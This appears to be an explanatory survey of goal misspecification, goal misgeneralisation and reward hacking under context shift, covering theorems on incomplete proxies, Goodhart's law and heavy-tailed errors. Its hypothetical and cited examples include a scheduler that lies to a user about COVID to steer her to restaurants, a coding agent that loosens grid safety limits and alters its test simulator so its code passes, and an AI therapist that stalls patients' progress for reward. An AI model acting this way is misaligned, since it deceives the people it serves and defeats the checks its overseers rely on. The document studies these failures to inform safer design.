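# Goal misspecification under context shift: how changing conditions make a well-performing AI produce harmful or biased results

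## How a capable system comes to serve the wrong goal

Goal misspecification is a design fault in which the goal that developers give an artificial intelligence (AI) system differs from the goal they intend. The difference may not matter while the system runs in the conditions for which they built and tested it. Context shift, which technical papers call distribution shift, is a change from those conditions. After such a change, pursuing the specified goal may no longer achieve the intended one, so a system that did well on every earlier test can begin to do harm or to treat one group of people worse than others. Much the same can happen when developers specify the right goal but the system learns a different one. In both cases the system still works competently, so the fault is hard to detect with an ordinary test of skill.

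### Training, rewards and proxies

Most current AI systems learn from data instead of following instructions that developers write for each task. Developers set up a training process in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network until the outputs score well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward, a number that goes up for desirable outputs and down for undesirable ones. The reward may come from a formula or from people who rate the outputs. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns to each situation an action or a probability for each possible action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that developers cannot fully predict or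 control the behaviour this process produces.

Developers can't easily write down everything they want from an AI system. A reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that designers would struggle to measure many of these factors and would have to weigh them against each other. So designers use a proxy, a quantity that correlates with the real aim in some conditions. In a traffic simulation, for example, a designer who wants short commutes might reward high average speed. Faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally.

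### Three goals and one scheduler

The intended goal is what the designers or users want the system to achieve. The specified goal is what they give it, in the form of a reward, label, metric or instruction. The learned goal is the one that best describes what the trained system does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls these the ideal, design and revealed objectives. A system has a learned goal in this sense if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it has no internal representation of the task and no desire to do it. Problems start because several goals can fit the same behaviour at once.

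In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, a developer trains an AI system before the COVID-19 pandemic to organise Alice's social life. Alice usually meets her friends for dinner in restaurants, so the system proposes a table, she accepts, and the feedback is good. The intended goal is to arrange meetings where Alice prefers to have them. But "arrange meetings in restaurants" fits the feedback equally well, and nobody could tell from the bookings which goal the system had learned. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. The system reminds her of the curry she has been missing and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID, and she agrees to go to the restaurant.

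This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The training feedback was correct, but the system still learned a different goal, which happened to agree with the intended one until the pandemic. Real systems have done this too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and Bengio and colleagues both give the example of a game-playing agent that was meant to collect a coin but learned to head for the coin's usual location.

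In *goal misspecification*, the objective itself is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. Suppose the developer of Alice's scheduler wanted something easy to count and rewarded it for the number of restaurant bookings she keeps. Until the pandemic, it would behave just like a scheduler with the correct reward. The two could then fail in exactly the same way but need different repairs, because they get different feedback. The scheduler with the correct reward earns full reward for arranging the video call, so further training in the new conditions should push it back towards what Alice wants. If only restaurant bookings are rewarded, the call earns nothing, and further training only makes the scheduler better at securing those bookings.

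*Over-optimisation* can happen without an outside change such as a pandemic. Suppose the reward is the number of times Alice sees a friend each month. Among the diaries a human secretary might draw up, a fuller one probably goes with a happier Alice. A system that searches more widely will find diaries no secretary would consider. It fills every evening and lunch hour, then splits one long dinner into four ten-minute coffees because four meetings count for more than one. One part of the task has crowded out the others, and by pursuing the proxy, the system has left the range in which the proxy worked. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this idea. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises the proxy and achieves less true reward than the base policy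 did. They observed it in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

Over-optimisation is strictly a form of misspecification, because it requires a specified goal that differs from the intended one. It deserves its own name because it is triggered by how hard the system optimises, whether or not the outside world changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that the faults can also combine. A developer may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise even that goal badly.

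Researchers use the terms differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. Some papers trace misspecification to goals that designers left underspecified, while Shah and colleagues use "underspecified" to explain misgeneralisation. Even with agreed terms, real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation, because the model may have seen few harmful requests in training and simply learned to be informative. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first. They may have rewarded answers of this kind, in which case the feedback was at fault. An outsider cannot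 tell which explanation is right without the training records.

### Why competence can make the harm worse

Many systems simply stop working in new conditions. If Alice's scheduler received its first request for a video call and sent invitations for the wrong day, or sent none, that would be a capability failure. Alice would soon notice and go back to using her own calendar. A scheduler with the wrong goal, however, would still be just as good at finding free evenings and persuading people.

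Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed skilfully, incurred repeated penalties and finished with a score well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Better engineering does not necessarily help. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with two learned components. One predicts each action's outcome, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. More accurate predictions should reduce capability failures, but they also let the system plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome if the scores are systematically off. For example, a scheduler with a more accurate model of Alice would find better arguments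 for the restaurant.

Some evidence suggests that failures may be less purposeful than this. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into a consistent part (the same wrong answer each time) and a scattered part (answers that vary from run to run). On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the scattered share grew as the models reasoned for longer. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and they conclude that this makes work on reward hacking and goal misspecification relatively more important. However, the scattered share can rise even when a model makes fewer errors overall,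 and the models they tested date from 2025, several generations back.

Harm caused by missing information is also a separate case. If nobody had told the scheduler about the pandemic or Alice's wishes, a restaurant booking would be what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a mistake, because the cause of the harm lies outside the system. The paper's example is a joke about death, made to a user who happens to be at a funeral. If the scheduler hears Alice ask for a video call and argues with her, the cause lies in the system or its training.

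Whether a result is harmful or only disappointing depends on what it is compared with. Much of the theory compares a policy with the best possible one and calls the shortfall regret. A scheduler that picks mediocre restaurants has some regret, but Alice may still be better off with it than without it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system, and calling it detrimental only if it is worse than that baseline. Alice could have arranged the video call herself, so a scheduler that persuades her to eat in a crowded dining room during a pandemic is probably detrimental. To grade the damage, they add a second, usually much lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase moves the outcome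 a tiny distance from the baseline towards that point, while a catastrophe moves it much of the way. The damage doesn't require malice, and Marklund and colleagues compare the danger to people who clear a rainforest for their own purposes and harm its animals as a by-product.

### How the context can shift

A change of conditions exposes a wrong goal only if it creates situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the worrying case, in which these distinguishing situations are very rare in training but make up almost all of deployment. While they are rare, feedback gives the system almost no reason to favour one goal over the other. Features of the world that never varied during training are therefore the most likely to hide a wrong goal. Among many possible examples, Shah and colleagues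 mention the absence of a pandemic, the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries.

Four kinds of shift recur in the research. The scheduler can illustrate each:

- **The world changes.** A pandemic begins, and people who liked restaurants now want video calls.
- **The system moves to another population or site.** A scheduler that learned from office workers in a large city goes on sale in villages that have no restaurant.
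- **The system's own actions change its surroundings.** Friends who dislike restaurants stop accepting invitations, until the diary seems to show that all of Alice's friends enjoy them.
- **The instructions or the supervision change.** Alice used to approve every booking, and now the scheduler confirms bookings without her.

Shifts that a system causes itself are easy to overlook because its recorded performance may stay good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an illustrative case in which a hospital uses a model to decide who may receive venovenous ECMO, a demanding treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%, which includes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients die without the treatment, which appears to confirm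 the prediction. Improvements in the equipment might meanwhile have made ECMO worthwhile for them, but the hospital doesn't find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* supports this account with a mathematical result. It characterises a set of models whose use harms a group of patients, even though the models still distinguish patients with good outcomes from those with bad ones at least as well as before deployment. A hospital that checked only this ability after deployment would not detect the harm.

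### What "biased" means

The case of the transplant patients is also an example of bias, which here means errors that fall systematically on one group of people. Statisticians use the word for any consistent error, whoever it affects, and Hägele and colleagues also call the consistent part of a model's error its bias. A scheduler that sends everybody to restaurants against their will is biased in the statistical sense but may still treat all groups alike.

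*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the more familiar case of decision systems that disproportionately reject loan applications from minority groups. A higher rejection rate alone does not prove bias as defined here. One would want to know whether, among applicants who would have repaid, the system rejected those from minority groups more often.

Context shift produces bias when conditions change for some people and stay the same for others. Imagine that thousands of people use the scheduler and that, late in the pandemic, most are glad to eat out again but those with weak immune systems are not. Average satisfaction stays high because nearly all the bad bookings go to this small group. Even without a shift, a system can fail one group from its first day if its developers trained it on data that contained few members of that group, or looked only at average results. Bengio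 and colleagues left bias out of their 2026 edition when they narrowed its scope to emerging risks, so readers need other sources on unfair decisions, above all audits.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

A mathematical proof shows what must follow from stated assumptions, for instance whether strong optimisation of an incomplete reward has to end badly, but observation is needed to find out how often those assumptions hold. In experiments with game-playing agents, researchers control both the reward and the change of conditions, so they can work out whether a failure came from the specified goal or from what the agent learned. Such experiments are a poor guide to how often these failures occur. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation. Experiments with language models are closer to the products people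 use, but the causes of failure are less certain because outside researchers seldom see the feedback a commercial model received.

Audits of decision systems compare outputs with outcomes for each group. They can show which groups the errors affect, but only sometimes why the errors occur. An accident investigation reconstructs one chain of events in detail, including what the human supervisors did, but it can't show how often such accidents happen because nobody investigates the days without one. Trials of remedies compare systems with and without some change in training or oversight, and they show whether the change helped under the conditions the researchers thought to test.

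## Proofs about incomplete goals and strong optimisation

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which leaving something out of a goal does great harm. In their model, a person values several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person can't list every attribute, and gives an AI system (the "robot") a proxy that names only some of them. The robot then changes the world step by step to push the proxy as high as resources allow.

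A state of the world is a list s = (s₁, …, s_L) of L attributes, and the proxy depends on J of them, with J < L. The person's utility is U(s), and a state is feasible if R(s) ≤ 0, where R measures resource use. Both U and R are continuous and strictly increase with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ.

### A recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes may sum to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer includes only A and B in the proxy.

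Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the robot raises A and B equally while C and D fall equally.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does what the designer hoped. Because the attributes are squared, raising one takes more away from the others as it grows. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it reduces diversity by seven times as much, and the last 0.14 points of proxy take away a combined two points of diversity and well-being. A designer who checked the system anywhere up to (5, 5, 5, 5) would have seen the proxy and utility rise together. In their own run of the example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually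 fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

### The two theorems

One theorem shows that if the robot's path settles at a state s*, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum, s*ₖ = bₖ. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so its path would not have settled. In the recommender, diversity and well-being end at zero. Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad those minimum values are.

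The other theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can drive the person's utility arbitrarily low. Optimisation is *u-costly* if it eventually brings that utility down to u or less. The theorem requires that the set of states with R(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u be compact for every u. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ lies below it. Conversely, without compactness, a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

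The proof uses the same swap. Among all feasible states with utility of at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. If the floor on attribute k is low enough, the robot can take a little more from k, give it to a named attribute and exceed that score. The states that score best on the proxy therefore have utility below u. This holds for any optimisation method, provided that the robot keeps optimising the proxy.

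"Arbitrarily low" means that utility can fall below any chosen u, provided the floor on the attributes is low enough for that u. The recommender example illustrates the theorem for u = 16, its starting utility, but its utility never drops below 14.1. Letting C and D go negative would not change this, since (−3)² uses as much of the budget as 3² and the robot would gain nothing by pushing them below zero. A sum of squares increases with each attribute only while the attributes are positive, so the example fails the theorem's conditions once attributes can be negative, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them.

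Utility can fall without limit only if lowering an attribute keeps freeing resources and the attribute can fall very far. For example, suppose an attribute at level x uses x + eˣ units from a budget of 100. If C and D can fall no lower than −100, the robot can raise A and B to about 5 each, and utility ends near −190. With a floor of −1,000, A and B reach about 7 each and utility ends near −1,986. The proof does not establish whether real attributes, such as community well-being, behave like this.

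### How optimisation changes its own context

Like the scheduler that filled Alice's diary, the recommender over-optimised its proxy without any change in the outside world. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

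In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, each a different way that optimisation produces conditions unlike those in which the proxy looked reliable.

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The players chosen are no longer a typical sample, and their height overstates their ability.
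- *Extremal.* Optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the proxy and goal went together, as happened to the recommender after (5, 5, 5, 5).
- *Causal.* The proxy and goal are correlated without the proxy causing the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A system that learns to lengthen its answers breaks the connection, and they get longer without getting better.
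- *Adversarial.* Somebody with other aims games the proxy, for instance a publisher who learns which headlines the recommender favours. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also uses the term for an AI system that actively manipulates its own proxy, which the models it studied in 2022 were too weak to do.

Designers can prepare for some kinds more easily than others. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional error as the easiest to handle, because ordinary statistics can adjust a high score for the luck that probably contributed to it. Extremal failures can involve a sudden change in behaviour that data from the normal range do not reveal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which also uses the four kinds, applies Goodhart's law to case studies of real metrics and argues that business practices and the online environment make the failures worse.

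A deployed system can also change the people on whom its designers tested it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommender whose user's stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The designer's test used the right underlying preference but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores correlated with real satisfaction at 0.8. The highest real satisfaction score was 56,539, but the candidate with the best test result achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, but it exposes a weakness of any test on a fixed set of data. An algorithm that learns nothing after deployment can still fail in this way if it influences its users.

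### Why the size of rare errors matters

The harm from selection depends heavily on the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G as a designer ranks options by M and keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction. The result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, for example, while human height has a light one.

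If the goal and the error are independent and both normally distributed, selection does almost no damage. M and G become less correlated among the top options, but very slowly, and G keeps improving. If the goal is confined between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, further selection eventually stops improving G. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed power law, G rises at first and then falls back to the level of a random choice, because a huge score almost always reflects a huge error. Further selection is then harmful compared with stopping earlier, but the end result is still no worse than not selecting at all.

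The outcome can be worse than that only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The average value of G then falls towards minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G.

They also derive a rough limit on selection when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. Even a correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the options only to about the top half, and narrowing them to the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

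Errors with lighter tails can sometimes do more harm than errors with heavier tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still grows without limit even as its correlation with the measure vanishes, which they call a benign outcome. In another case, where large errors occur with low values of the goal, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer therefore needs to know how errors relate to the goal as well as how large they can get.

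Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard for language models. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. To stop the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. If the reward model overrates some answers by an enormous amount t, and the trained model gives such answers with probability c/t, its average reward rises by roughly c, however large c is. As t grows, these answers become so rare that the penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all other answers stay the same, so true quality does not improve.

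Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Their proof also does not show that training would find the bad policies, which are only one of many families of policies that score well.

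In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from this work. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They regard the harmful regime as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. Their point about prediction is a good one, and researchers who measured turning points in language models found them after the fact. But not knowing the shape of the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the failure they describe.

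### Proxies that can never backfire

A designer might look for a proxy whose score can never rise while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise one total and lower the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

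The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic (worth 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Rewarding the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

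That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with a probability of one half earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but 1 for the owner, so the two rankings disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Random policies let the agent vary those frequencies smoothly, so any real difference in the weights makes the rankings disagree somewhere.

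The result covers far more environments than the theorems on incomplete proxies, but its conclusion is weaker because it proves only that a bad exchange exists, not that training would ever make it. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the standard clearly too restrictive, because in effect only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet it. However, any finite set of policies allows some useful unhackable pair of reward functions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a trusted reference policy, and proves a guarantee for them.

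### Rewarding a step on the way

Designers also go wrong by including too much in a reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that give credit for a means to the goal. Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and the real goal with a large reward M. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to move to the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

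With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. To encourage progress, the designer might change the stepping stone's reward from −1 to 1, which is still only a hundredth of the reward for the real goal. Under this proxy, a full round earns 101, or about 0.99 per step, while staying on the stepping stone forever earns 1 per step. So the agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

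Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough. The environment is this sensitive because the agent cannot visit the real goal often but can repeat the useful, unrewarding step any number of times. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and earns the AI no further reward, so the AI never moves on to longer exercises.

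Human feedback can produce this fault even when the designer adds no bonus. People who compare two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A common training method treats these preferences as judgements of only what happened in the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the method learns how promising each state is and uses that as the reward. They prove the worst outcome only for the three-state example, but they also point to an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

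### Catastrophe from a fixed goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the broadest claim. It considers goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest proxy score. In this model, an incompetent agent is fairly safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to obtain it.

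Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward r* the proxy r̂ must contain if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, v)

I is the amount of shared information in bits. The value v is roughly what the agent would achieve for people by maximising an arbitrary reward. The term d is the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities V† and v, and it grows as v approaches zero. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over possible environments. When p is small and the designer lists only one safe outcome, the agent probably can't reach it, so the designer must in effect supply a long list of alternatives.

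The bound can be large or small. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one is good gives no information about similar ones. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help if outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. Human preferences probably generalise more widely than either version allows, and the proof does not cover that case.

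They illustrate this with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Then for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount, combined with some positive level of optimisation, beats the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand turn out better than others. Limited capability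 can therefore improve results even with a poor proxy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable level of optimisation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorems on incomplete proxies assume that every attribute competes with every other. If a recommender could improve engagement without reducing diversity, leaving diversity out of the proxy would do no harm. The theorems also assume that the robot never stops optimising. Stopping the recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) would give the designer a utility of 20, the highest the budget allows, but the designer would need to observe diversity and well-being to know when to stop it.

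Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves want designers to drop the assumption that the goal stays fixed. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, against 1/14 for diversity and well-being. So A + B was a good proxy at the start and stopped being one because the state changed. If the person keeps updating the list to name the most sensitive attributes as the state changes, utility is guaranteed to rise until the leading sensitivities are equal. In the recommender, that happens at (5, 5, 5, 5).

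They also consider a robot that must leave unnamed attributes unchanged. This prevents the damage but can also prevent the benefit. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the robot could not improve on its starting point. Combining the two ideas works better in theory. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. This process converges on the best feasible state.

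These guarantees hold only if the person can observe the state and knows which attributes matter most in it. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the goal, and it must not waste resources. If it might sacrifice a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Marklund and colleagues also propose continual updating as a remedy for their catastrophe result, but leave open when it would work. Updating can help only if the robot lets the person revise its goal, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume rather than prove.

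## Definitions and proofs about goals that training cannot tell apart

The theorems on incomplete proxies assume that the reward differs from what people want. As the example of Alice's scheduler showed, a correct reward can lead to a similar result, because feedback covers only the situations that occur in training.

Shah and colleagues treat a neural network with settings θ as a function from inputs to outputs. Before the pandemic, a network with settings θ₁, which books whatever Alice prefers, and one with settings θ₂, which always books restaurants, both get the highest possible score, so their scores cannot be used to tell them apart.

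### What settles the choice

Which goal a network learns depends partly on chance, since training starts from random settings. Shah and colleagues expect *inductive bias* to matter more. This is the built-in tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others that score equally well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this bias may favour a proxy. A proxy may depend on simpler features, as "book a table" is simpler than "work out where Alice would like to meet". It may also offer success more often. For example, evolution selected humans for the number of their descendants, but people care more about food and love, which are easier to pursue from day to day. The paper also cites 2010 work finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more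 of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

A proxy can replace the intended goal only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the system tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail when conditions change. The proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They conclude that the outcome depends mostly on the inductive bias.

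Ngo and colleagues argue that a very capable system would not necessarily pursue what its developers meant, even if it could work that out, because the system does not choose its own goal. The training algorithm selects for high scores and for whatever its biases favour, such as simplicity, so a desirable goal has no advantage unless it scores better or is simpler.

### Telling an agent from a device

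To say that a system has learned the wrong goal, researchers need a way to recognise a goal in behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a system produces. An "agent" acts to obtain some reward R. A "device" follows some fixed rule d without aiming at anything. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

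p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities that researchers assign in advance to each possible reward and each possible rule. Each sum therefore averages over all the goals, or all the rules, that might explain the behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new conditions, it earns low reward and p_agent(τ) is on average greater than p_device(τ).

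Langosco and colleagues checked the definition without training any systems. On a 20-by-20 grid with one goal square, they wrote four kinds of path, each starting from a random square, and calculated the probability that an agent had produced each one.

| Kind of path | Goal square | Behaviour | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Usual place | Takes the shortest path to the goal | 0.9999 |
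| Goal misgeneralisation | Moved | Takes the shortest path to the usual place | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Usual place | Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Correct generalisation | Moved | Takes the shortest path to the goal | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly separates purposeful movement from wandering, but it gives the same result for the wrong goal and the right one, so the definition relies on low reward to tell the two goals apart. Langosco and colleagues set no threshold for "low". One possible threshold is the baseline that Marklund and colleagues use, which is the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the system.

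The check was also easy because the devices in it could respond only to the type of square in front of them. They had no information about their position, so they could hardly imitate a direct walk to a distant square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that, for a large neural network, it is hard to choose sensible probabilities to assign to goals in advance, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Their definition therefore clarifies the term more than it helps anyone diagnose a commercial system.

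### Requiring the ability to do the right thing

Shah and colleagues also require that the system was able to pursue the intended goal in the new conditions. They count a system as capable of a task if developers could get it to do the task well much more quickly than by teaching it from scratch, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. Goal misgeneralisation then means that the system has the capabilities the intended goal needs, but its behaviour fits some other goal.

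The two definitions classify some failures differently. Suppose a scheduler has learned to use restaurant websites but not to set up video calls, and it books a table when Alice asks for a call. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralisation because the scheduler acts purposefully and earns low reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure because the scheduler would need long training to set up a call. Their definition is more useful for repairing the scheduler, since it distinguishes a system that lacks a skill from one that has the skill and applies it to something else.

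It also covers systems outside reinforcement learning, including language models that receive only a prompt with examples. But "quickly" has no exact meaning, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. They also accept that a system need not have one true learned goal. For example, "book restaurants" and "book places Alice has visited before" might describe the scheduler equally well during the pandemic.

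### When distinguishing situations are rare

Training often includes a few situations in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a theorem on how many are too few. It scales rewards so that the total a policy can earn in any situation lies between 0 and 1. It then uses four numbers:

- α is the share of training situations that are distinguishing.
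- β is the share of deployment situations that are distinguishing, and is larger than α.
- C is the loss that pursuing the proxy can cause in each distinguishing situation, compared with the best policy there.
- ε is the amount by which the result of training may fall short of the best possible average reward.

The theorem assumes that in every other situation, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It states that if α is no greater than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best possible result in training, but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there.

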